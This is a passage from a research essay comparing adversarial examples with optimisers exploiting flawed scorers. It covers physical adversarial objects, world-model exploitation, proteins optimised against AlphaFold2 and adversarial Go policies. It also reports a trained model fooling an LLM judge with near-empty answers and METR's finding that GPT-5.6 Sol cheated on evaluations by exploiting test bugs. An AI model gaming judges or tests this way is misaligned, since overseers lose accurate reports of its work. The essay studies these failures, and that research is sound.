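Tramèr and colleagues trace excessive invariance to features of the data that are predictive and hard to disturb but have little to do with what people mean. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. A network that relies on this count can withstand large changes to the image, but someone can turn the 8 into a different digit without changing the count much. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar account of sensitivity errors, except that the predictive features are easy to disturb. In both cases the data don't determine the intended concept, and the network learns something else that fits the data. Sensitivity and invariance errors share a cause at that general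 level, but knowing this is of limited use because removing the fragile features leaves the robust but misleading ones in place.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports the same increase in vulnerability and argues that the term "adversarial example" covers several limitations of models, some perhaps not yet discovered.

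These results and those of Salvatore and colleagues can both be true, because they concern different parts of the space. They seem to conflict because robust networks ought to be less invariant if they classify far fewer pictures as "cat". Training against small changes adds a region around each training picture to the set the network assigns to that picture's class, including some pictures that people would label differently. It also appears to move this set away from the noise that fills most of the space. Tramèr and colleagues mention a related result, that in robust networks it is hard to find pictures of different classes that produce nearly the same final scores when there is no limit on the size of the change.

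Training that reduces sensitivity errors near natural pictures also seems to reduce confident errors far from them, as we would expect if they had the same cause. But it doesn't reduce invariance errors near natural pictures, and may add to them. A molecular smile or a pinch of poison is more like an invariance error, which is a reason not to extend the result to edge instantiation as a whole.

### What a robust classifier's favourite pictures look like

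A more direct way to test whether better behaviour near the data improves the distant extremes is to run the search and look at the result. Santurkar, Tsipras, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used gradients to change a picture to maximise an adversarially trained classifier's score for a chosen class. The resulting pictures were realistic enough to use for several image-generation tasks, although the classifier had not been trained to generate images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes how the same procedure produces imperceptible, meaningless changes with an ordinary classifier.

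This is probably the best evidence that the errors are connected. The training covered only small changes to natural pictures, but it changed where a much longer search ends up. The result also bears on Soares's demand to see a human-looking image that scores highest as a face. A gradient search on a robust classifier comes much closer to that test than a face generator does, because it actually searches for a high score.

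It doesn't fully meet the demand. The search finds a high-scoring picture, but nobody knows whether its score is near the highest possible. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the samples from most of their networks still looked like noise. One network with 43% accuracy under attack produced nothing recognisable in any class. One of the most robust networks, with 71% accuracy under attack, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from its accepted sets of lowest dimension. Seven years after the work on image synthesis, robust training had improved the results of such searches but had not made them reliable.

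As classifiers' perception becomes more like people's, attacks on the classifiers start to work on people too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2023 experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to withstand changes of Euclidean size 1, 3 or 10. They then searched for changes of size up to 30 that would make the classifiers assign a different class. Two photographs from the collection they used typically differ by about 130, so the altered picture stays much closer to its original than to other photographs. A change of size 30, spread evenly, would move each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255.

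Gaziv and colleagues showed people the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, and the alterations changed what they reported seeing. Random changes of the same size had no effect. Gaziv and colleagues call these short paths between apparently distant categories "wormholes". A decade earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had found the same difference between searched-for and random changes in neural networks. However, the changes that affect people are much larger, and the viewers had little time to look.

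This is an improvement in the classifier, because its remaining errors increasingly coincide with changes that people also see, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use people's judgement as the standard. If the viewers now report a different animal, Tramèr and colleagues' definition would count the classifier as correct, since it takes people's answer as the true label, even though the same people might change their answer if they had more time. A planner that maximises the output of a scorer with human-like perception could then find something that people approve of only because it fools them too.

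Human-like perception would not help with the poisoned burrito either, because a person shown a photograph of it would also call it a burrito.

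## What can be reached through actions in the world

A scorer's errors matter to a planner only if the planner's actions can produce the situations where those errors occur. An attacker who edits a digital picture can set every pixel separately. When a planner pours water or moves a box, each action changes thousands of details at once, in a pattern determined by physics. One argument that adversarial examples and edge instantiation are different phenomena is therefore that a planner can't produce the faint, coordinated patterns behind adversarial examples.

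### Twenty controls instead of 10,000 pixels

The linear scorer from earlier has 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01. Its gradient is the list of weights, which has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. The attacker's coordinated change also has length 1 and points in exactly the same direction as the gradient, so it raises the score by 1.

Now give a planner 20 controls, each of which moves the state of the world along its own random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient and to one another, so moving one control by a length of 1 typically changes the score by about 0.01. The planner does best by using all 20 controls in proportion to their effects. A combined move of length 1 then raises the score by about

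√(20 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.045.

To gain as much as the attacker, the planner has to move about 22 times as far.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this. If an attacker can change a picture only along m random directions in a space of d dimensions, the smallest change that alters a linear classifier's label is about √(d/m) times the smallest change an unrestricted attacker needs. With d = 10,000 and m = 20, the factor is √500, or about 22. Their bounds are tight only when m is in the hundreds. With m = 20, the factor falls between roughly 19 and 27 about two-thirds of the time.

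A similar result holds for deep networks if the boundaries between their classes are nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues tested networks on three sets of images, restricting the changes to as few as one direction for every 100 dimensions. The size of the change needed to fool the networks was on average within 10% of the prediction. An attacker who can use only 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large, which may still be too small to notice in a detailed photograph.

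So having few directions to push in protects the scorer less than one might expect, because a planner, unlike the classic attacker, doesn't have to keep its changes small. It can push its controls 22 times as far, if their range allows it.

The distance affects what the failure looks like. A change of length 22, spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, moves each input by about 0.22 instead of 0.01, which people would easily see in a picture whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The planner exploits the same small weights as the attacker but visibly alters the world, so a single flaw in the scorer could produce an invisible perturbation for the attacker and something closer to an extreme outcome for the planner. This assumes that the scorer stays linear over the whole distance, which a neural network may not.

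Counting controls also understates the planner's freedom, because the planner can reset each control at every step of a plan. The factor falls from 22 to about 2.2 if 20 controls over 100 steps move the world in 2,000 different directions, but it stays at 22 if each control always moves the world in the same direction. The planner also has to query the scorer to find out which way to push each control.

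### Controls that follow meaningful features

Random directions are a poor model of most actions, which tend to change things people have words for, such as the amount of water in a cauldron. Designers train scorers to respond to such things.

Suppose one of the 20 controls pours water, and the cosine of the angle between its direction and the gradient is 0.5. Moving this control by a length of 1 raises the score by 0.5, about eleven times what 20 random controls achieve together. The planner now has to move only twice as far as the attacker for the same gain. The best mixture of all 20 controls gains

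√(0.5² + 19 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.502,

so the 19 random controls add only 0.002, and the planner might as well just pour water. With a linear scorer, it keeps pouring for as long as it can, and the result is a flood.

This supports the view that the phenomena are different in practice, since a planner with meaningful controls can easily produce edge instantiation and has little to gain from faint patterns. But this holds only while more water raises the score. Suppose a trained scorer's rating stops rising at four buckets. The slope along the water control falls to zero, and the planner, having used up the intended way of raising its score, can gain more only by exploiting the scorer's quirks through the other 19 controls.

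Adversarial examples can also be built from patterns that people recognise. Fawzi and colleagues restricted one attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written across a photograph in various places and sizes. These combinations spanned only 1/228 as many dimensions as the full image space. They still found a mixture of faint words that changed the network's label while leaving the photograph looking the same. Similarly, an observer could understand each of a planner's actions but not their combined effect on the scorer.

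### Objects that fool cameras

Attackers who work on real objects, such as printed signs, face a different obstacle because they can choose thousands of colours on the surface but not where the camera will be.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that attacks on self-driving cars would fail because a moving camera sees each sign from many distances and angles. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool a detector, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints. With one of the attacks, the detector found 29% of the altered signs from 0.5 metres away, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

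The evidence was weaker than the title implied, because the detector also missed most unaltered signs at the longer distance. One attack, which was designed against a traffic-sign classifier and produced coarser patterns, worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues also left open whether somebody could construct an object that fools a network from most viewpoints. If nobody could, they expected adversarial examples to have little practical importance.

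Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, constructed such objects. Instead of attacking one picture, they attacked the average over many possible views:

maximise the average over views t of [log P(wrong class | t(x′)) − λ × visible change].

Here x′ is the object's altered surface, t turns the surface into a picture from a random distance and angle under random lighting, and λ sets the penalty for visible changes. They also included camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. They 3D-printed a turtle meant to pass for a rifle and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, a turtle in 2% and something else in 16%. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso did so in 59% of its photographs.

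The wider the range of views an adversarial object had to work from, the more the object had to be changed. The measured average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for simulated three-dimensional objects as for flat pictures that only had to work under rotation, rescaling and similar disturbances.

This attack has the same form as planning. Athalye and colleagues chose an action, predicted the range of pictures that might result, and maximised an expected score. Their predictions only roughly approximated printing and photography, yet the classifier still misclassified the objects in the real world. The attack could therefore reach the classifier's errors despite uncertainty about outcomes, although it needed larger changes. We can learn less from the turtle about a planner with few controls, because the attack could adjust so many colours on the turtle's surface.

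Later in 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) reported physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, though the objects also needed large changes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still calls adversarial examples a huge risk for automated driving. *PHANTOM* (2025) exploits the dependence on viewpoint by attacking with anamorphic art, which looks right only from certain angles. It notes that an earlier attack with projectors worked only at night.

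Making a car do the wrong thing takes more than fooling its detector, because the car also tracks objects across video frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully designed ones. The 2017 prediction that adversarial examples would hardly matter to a moving camera has not held up well, but it is less clear how often a successful attack on the detector would cause an accident.

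### Plans that work only in the model

Many planners use a learned world model to predict the next state from the current one and an action. These predictions contain errors, and a search for a high score can find them as well as the scorer's errors.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, demonstrated this with a task based on the video game Doom. The player moves left or right to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on 10,000 games played with random actions, then trained a controller entirely inside the model. An evolutionary search set the controller's 1,088 parameters without gradients. In early experiments, the search found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

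The researchers could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and then tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature during training | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
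| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Controllers with almost perfect scores inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than a player that moved at random, which survived for 210 steps. More randomness in the model made it harder to exploit, but too much made it too difficult to learn in.

The first row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire whatever the controller does, so every controller benefits from the error and none has to search for it. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because only certain movements make them vanish. They also show that an agent may need few controls, since moving left and right over many steps was enough to find errors in a model of the whole game.

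Janner, Du and colleagues wrote in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) that plans made with learned models often "look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". They cited earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves. They added that engineers tended to avoid the problem by choosing simple gradient-free searches, such as the cross-entropy method.

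Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether such searches avoid it. Each problem has a starting state and a goal image, and the planner looks for a sequence of 25 actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In each of 30 rounds, the cross-entropy method samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and samples the next round around them. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

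On a task called Wall, which requires going through a door between two rooms, the plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance from the goal kept falling even as the real distance rose. By the 30th round, the plans no longer solved 52% of the problems they had solved in some earlier round.

They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. Exploitation is therefore common in these planners, but searching for a good predicted outcome doesn't always end in an error.

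One precaution is to keep every action within the range in the training data. On Wall, this reduced the loss from 52% to 37%. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, 97% of the actions were already within that range, and the loss stayed at 16%. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose result the model predicted wrongly. Limiting individual actions did not prevent this, which is a serious problem for the argument that actions keep a planner away from adversarial inputs.

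The failures on Wall arose partly because the training data recorded positions that didn't match the images, and the plans exploited the mismatch. A model fine-tuned on corrected data solved 82% of the problems. Tian and colleagues reached 76% without changing the model. They trained a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, the total of the five actions between them, then penalised plans whose actions didn't add up to that total. This check can catch an imagined movement through the wall even when the predicted states look convincing, because the planned actions don't match the movement.

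Gradient-based planners have the same problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes adversarial action sequences that take the model into states that were rare or absent in training, where small errors build up from step to step. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model on the sequences that planning produces.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) uses the difference between actions and pixels. Its planner adjusts the predicted states along the way as well as the actions, so it could exploit tiny changes to those states, much as an attacker exploits pixels. To prevent this, the planner blocks the gradient through the states that enter the model and keeps only the gradient through the actions. However, the results on Wall and Cube show that actions can also exploit the model's errors.

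Researchers have also seen exploitation in robots. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to put its hand into a lifting pose because this made the box in the world model teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and used the recordings to correct the model.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports several training runs in which the policy exploited a world model's false predictions with actions that made little sense in reality. The resulting policies often still worked well on the real robot, although exploitation can also lower real success. Some world models are biased towards predicting success, which makes exploitation more likely. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared several robot world models' predicted success rates with those in a simulator, and found that the baseline models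 often showed failed grasps as completed. A policy that never succeeds would have a predicted success rate of about 9%, according to the line fitted to those models' results. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that training on such predictions can teach a policy to exploit them.

These failures are adversarial examples in the broad sense, since a search finds an input on which a learned model is confidently wrong. They are less like edge instantiation. An agent that floods the workplace gets the outcome it predicted, whereas a robot that reaches for a teleporting box doesn't get the box. The robot fails at its own goal, so it has a reason to correct its world model. The flooding agent has no such reason to correct the scorer that defines its goal.

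The predicted outcomes weren't extreme either. In nearly all the failed plans on Wall and Cube, the predicted final state was about as close to the training data as real images were. The planner predicted that it would reach an ordinary goal but chose actions that didn't lead there.

Replanning after observing the real results should therefore help more with errors in a world model than with errors in a scorer. It may not help much, though. On Cube, the planner succeeded 64% of the time when it planned once and 70% when it could replan. Replanning also doesn't help if the first failure does irreparable damage.

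### Proteins designed against a predictor

Protein designers can control a real object in almost as much detail as a digital picture. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that depends on their sequence. AlphaFold2, a neural network, predicts the shape from the sequence and gives the prediction a confidence score. Designers can search for a sequence with a high score, put the corresponding gene into bacteria, and see whether the protein forms as predicted.

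In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) did this for structures made of several identical chains. They started from random sequences and made random changes, favouring those that improved AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted structure. Most searches settled on a design within a few hundred steps.

Wicky and colleagues tested 150 protein designs, all of which scored above 0.7 out of 1 on both confidence measures. Virtually none produced a significant amount of soluble protein. Among the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the intended number of chains and a measured profile that fitted the predicted structure. The researchers suspected that the search had produced "adversarial sequences", and compared them to the unrealistic pictures that result from maximising an image classifier's score.

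They then kept the predicted backbones, the paths the chains follow through space, and discarded the sequences. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposed 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone. AlphaFold2 now only checked these candidates instead of guiding hundreds of successive changes, and the laboratory results were very different.

| | Original sequences | Replacement sequences |
|---|---|---|
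| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Soluble in significant amounts | virtually none | 71 |
| Size fitted the intended structure | not given | 50 |
| Confirmed number of chains | none | at least 21 |

Seven replacement designs also yielded crystal structures, and the atoms' positions typically differed from the design by only 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The original search had therefore found shapes that real proteins can take, along with sequences that don't produce them. A search against a flawed scorer can be partly right, and in this case the designers could separate the usable shapes from the faulty sequences.

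An updated version of RoseTTAFold, a second structure predictor, made low-confidence predictions for most of the original sequences but high-confidence predictions for almost all the replacements. This suggests that the original search exploited weaknesses peculiar to AlphaFold2. But another network wrote the replacements, and AlphaFold2 had much less influence on them. Wicky and colleagues did not establish how much each change contributed to the improvement.

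AlphaFold2 can be useful as a filter for binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* used AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold to screen designs from an older, energy-based method, and success rates rose nearly tenfold. The search that produced those designs had not used the predictors, so the designs were not especially likely to pass the screen because of the predictors' errors.

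BindCraft, a 2025 program for designing binders, returned to direct optimisation against AlphaFold2, this time with gradients. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains that BindCraft first optimises the binder against a version of AlphaFold2 trained on complexes of several proteins. A network such as ProteinMPNN then rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the target. Finally, a version of AlphaFold2 that was not trained on such complexes checks the result.

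According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, the developers report that 10% to 100% of the designs they tested succeeded, depending on the target. Up to nine in ten designs that passed the program's checks could therefore still fail, but *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts the success rates of earlier methods generally below 1%. The surface that binds to the target still comes from the gradient search, so maximising AlphaFold2's score can produce a working design, at least when combined with other checks.

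Protein design also weakens the argument that actions are too coarse to exploit a scorer's finer errors. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, has 20^100 possible sequences, and a laboratory can make whichever one a search selects. The planner with 20 controls needed a change 22 times as large because it had so few ways to affect the world, and better manufacturing would give it more ways. Yudkowsky's example of molecular smiley faces already requires such precise control, since an agent could hardly fill space with them by pouring water or moving boxes.

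## What the searcher must know about the scorer

The search that produced the faulty protein sequences found AlphaFold2's errors without using gradients. Most attacks on classifiers use the model's weights, but a planner may see only the results of its actions. If finding a scorer's errors required the weights, we would learn little from laboratory attacks about what a planner could find.

*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, explains why the weights help an attacker so much. Engineers train a network by using gradients to adjust its parameters so that it makes fewer errors. An attacker can use the same method to adjust the input so that the network makes more errors, so anyone who can train a model this way can also attack it.

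### Estimating the gradient from scores

A searcher without the weights can measure the slope instead. Let S be the score, u the current settings of the controls and h a small change. The slope along control i is approximately

[S(u with control i moved by h) − S(u)] / h.

This method, called finite differences, takes one evaluation at the current settings and one more for each control. The planner with 20 controls therefore needs 21 evaluations. An attacker who wants the slope for each of 10,000 pixels needs 10,001, or 476 times as many. Because it has few controls, the planner must move 22 times as far as the attacker for the same gain, but it also needs far fewer evaluations to learn the slopes.

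With a linear scorer, one round of measurements is enough, because the slopes are the same everywhere. A neural network's slopes change as the input moves, so the searcher has to measure them again after each step. Over 100 steps, the planner needs 2,100 evaluations and the attacker just over a million.

The planner needs more readings when the score is noisy. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and moving one of the random controls by a length of 1 changes the score by about 0.01. To measure that effect with a standard error half its size, the planner needs about 800 readings at each of the 21 settings, or 16,800 in all. The control that pours water raises the score by 0.5, which a single pair of readings is usually enough to detect.

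A planner that learns from noisy results will therefore discover that water raises its score long before it finds the scorer's faint quirks. This is another reason to treat the phenomena as different in practice, but it doesn't apply to a planner that can run its scorer on imagined outcomes, because those scores have no noise and take only computing time to get.

### Attacking a substitute

Some systems report only a label, such as "airplane", without a score. A tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change the label, so finite differences usually give zero. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that hiding the score is a poor defence because the model still misclassifies every picture it misclassified before, and the attacker has only lost some clues about where to look.

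The attacker can recover those clues by training a substitute. They submit inputs of their choice, record the labels, and train their own network to reproduce them. They know this network's weights, so they can use its gradient to build adversarial examples, then try those on the original model. OpenAI reports that the original very often misclassifies them too. In its tests, this attack often worked against models with the two best defences of the time, even where a direct attack failed, because the defences had mostly hidden the gradient and left many of the errors in place.

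A misleading gradient can also make a defence look better than it is. Carlini describes a classifier presented at a leading security conference that became more accurate when its designers attacked it. When he reversed the direction of the attack, its accuracy fell from about 92% to 5%.

Using a substitute requires queries and computing time, and some attacks fail because not every error carries over to the target. Crawford and colleagues found that when an attacker could make only the smallest changes, nearly two-thirds of the successful attacks barely affected other copies of the same network. An attacker who works through a substitute will mostly find errors that many networks share.

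A planner can also use a substitute. Turner's evaluation-child plans with a mental model of his mother, which he can consult as often as he likes without asking her. If a plan fools only his model, she won't approve when she sees the result. If it exploits an error that the model learned from her judgements, she may approve too.

### Opponents that learn only from results

The first attacks on game-playing networks resembled attacks on classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes small changes to the screens of four Atari games, computed with full access to the player's network. Networks trained with each of three algorithms were vulnerable. But in a real contest, an opponent can change what the other player sees only by moving.

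In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues let the attacker act only by moving. In one game, a simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another that tries to block it. They froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only at the end of each game for winning or losing. The blocker's training used the runner's actions but not its weights or the activity inside its network.

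The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so an unfamiliar sight alone was not enough to confuse the runner. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker but lost 78% against a normal one.

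Training the blocker took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training. Adam Gleave told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the experiments run in under a day on a desktop computer. That is little computation, but it involves far more than 21 evaluations. The blocker received only one result per game, after a long series of actions, so training had to identify which actions had affected the result.

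The number of things the attacker could control also seemed to matter. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, each wrestler observes 24 numbers describing the positions of its opponent's joints. In the version with four-legged robots, it observes only 15, and the learned opponents did much worse. Gleave cautioned that four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer numbers to control. He suspected that an opponent with only two coordinates to vary would find this kind of attack very hard.

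Rules that restricted the attacker also helped the defender. In humanoid sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the learned opponent knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying on the ground. One wrestler fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the learned opponent won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

The blocker's score was accurate, since it did win. The mistake was in the runner's policy, for which the blocker's posture was an adversarial example. But if an engineer had wanted a skilled blocker and had used the win rate against this runner as the goal, the result would be a robot that gets an excellent score by lying on the floor, which looks very much like edge instantiation. Which term applies depends on whether the scorer we are discussing is the runner's policy or the engineer's win rate. Finding the posture required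 no knowledge of either robot's weights.

Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and got blockers that won at least as often as the first. These mostly won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, so the retraining had given the runner some protection against being confused.

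### The same attack on a superhuman player

The simulated robots were not especially good at their sports, which might explain their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried the method on KataGo. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but could not see its weights or compute its gradient.

Their first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A simple added rule blocked its strategy, so they repeated the attack and got the opponent mentioned earlier, which won 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Both opponents lose to human amateurs.

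Wang and colleagues also measured how much worse an attacker does after training against the wrong program. Without further training, the second opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are far below 97%, though remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. So someone who understands a weakness can exploit it without access to the network.

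KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind. The old opponent then lost almost every game. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is still superhuman.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained opponents.

| Defence | Games won by a new opponent | Computing used for the attack |
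|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made positions | 92% | 8% of the defence's |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 90% | 26% of the defended program's |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% | not given |

The program that went through nine rounds of training could beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. The variations that defeated it looked minor to people and were no harder for them to defend against. The training still helped, since the program's last opponent won only 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program can learn to resist a fixed attack with little computing, but not an attacker who adapts. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

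All these attackers trained against a fixed target. Gleave compared this to playing chess against someone whose memory you can wipe after each game, so you can keep trying until you find a blunder they make every time. A scorer that nobody updates gives a planner the same advantage. If people correct the scorer as they watch the planner, some of what the planner has learned no longer applies.

### When the scorer is part of the agent

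An agent that plans against its own value function has as much access to its scorer as the classic attacker has. The network that rates outcomes is part of the same program as the planner, so the planner can query it without noise or consequences, and can use its gradient if the designers have allowed for that. The agent doesn't need a substitute model or an estimate of the gradient.

The attacker also knows that the picture shows a dog, while the planner can't tell which of its high ratings are mistakes. But a search for the highest rating works just as well without that knowledge, so the planner can find the scorer's errors without recognizing them.

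KataGo is the nearest tested case. Like AlphaGo, it searches ahead and rates positions with its own network. In most of the games it lost, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% almost throughout, often until one move before the ring of stones was captured. KataGo's planner had full access to its scorer and chose moves that led to positions the scorer badly overrated. However, it needed an opponent to steer it there, and neither self-play nor years of use by Go players had exposed the weakness.

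The opponent's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, from 97% at about 4,000 positions per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Extra search helps in Go because the rules determine who has won, and a deep enough search eventually reaches the capture. An agent whose value network defines its goal has no such result to check against, so searching further only finds more outcomes for the same network to rate.

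Carlini argues that studying deliberate attacks is useful even when nobody expects an attacker, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't, chance won't either. The same reasoning applies to a planner with less information than the attacker, provided both search the same region. A strong attack that fails with full access to the weights is therefore reassuring about planners. A successful attack is weaker evidence about them, since a planner with only noisy results might never find the error.

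### Policies trained against a model judge

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers during training. The model in training sees only the verdicts, which carry even less information than a score. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the model learned to fool the judge from verdicts alone. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and replied yes or no. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, usually a generic opening with no solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

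Yes-or-no verdicts can be enough to lead a model to exploit a judge's errors. Suppose a model writes an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts 67% of empty answers but only 30% of real attempts. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The odds of an empty answer then rise by a factor of 0.67/0.30, or about 2.2, in every round. After nine rounds, more than half the answers are empty. If the model had never written an empty answer, this training would not have produced any. So unlike a searcher with the gradient, one that sees only verdicts has to find an error by chance before it can exploit it.

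Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers on questions from five sets. The last column below shows how well each judge agreed with people about ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one answer on one set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
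| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

An error that surfaced in training against one judge thus also affected judges from other companies, with no further search. Ordinary tests did little to reveal it. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two-thirds of the near-empty answers.

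The retrained judge learned from 20,000 additional examples, each the first sentence of a longer answer, labelled "no". None matched any of the ten test answers, so the improvement generalised. But ten fixed answers are a much easier test than a model that keeps training against the judge. KataGo's developers also defended it against the attack they knew about, and a newly trained opponent got around the defence.

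The collapse is strong evidence that a search can find a learned scorer's errors without access to its weights, its gradients or even a numerical score. It resembles an adversarial example because the judge was plainly wrong, and edge instantiation because ordinary optimisation drove the answers to an extreme nobody wanted.

### Agents that work out how they are scored

A searcher can also learn about its scorer by reasoning. A language-model agent has been trained on a great deal of text about software tests and grading, so it may guess what a test checks before submitting anything. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment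 or uses strategies the task forbids.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
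| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the larger estimates lie far outside the test's range. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Other benchmark results led METR to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

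METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which no image attack involves. This kind of knowledge leads to different errors, because a gradient can't reveal a variable that the score ignores, but an agent that understands what a test is for can see what it fails to check. METR's tests check the answer and not how the model obtained it, so a model that gets the right answer by cheating resembles the agent that fills the cauldron but floods the floor.

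So what the searcher knows about the scorer partly determines which phenomenon we see. Gradients are best for finding faint patterns that a network is too sensitive to, and reasoning is best for finding things the scorer leaves out. Trial and error can find either kind of flaw if it comes across that kind often enough.

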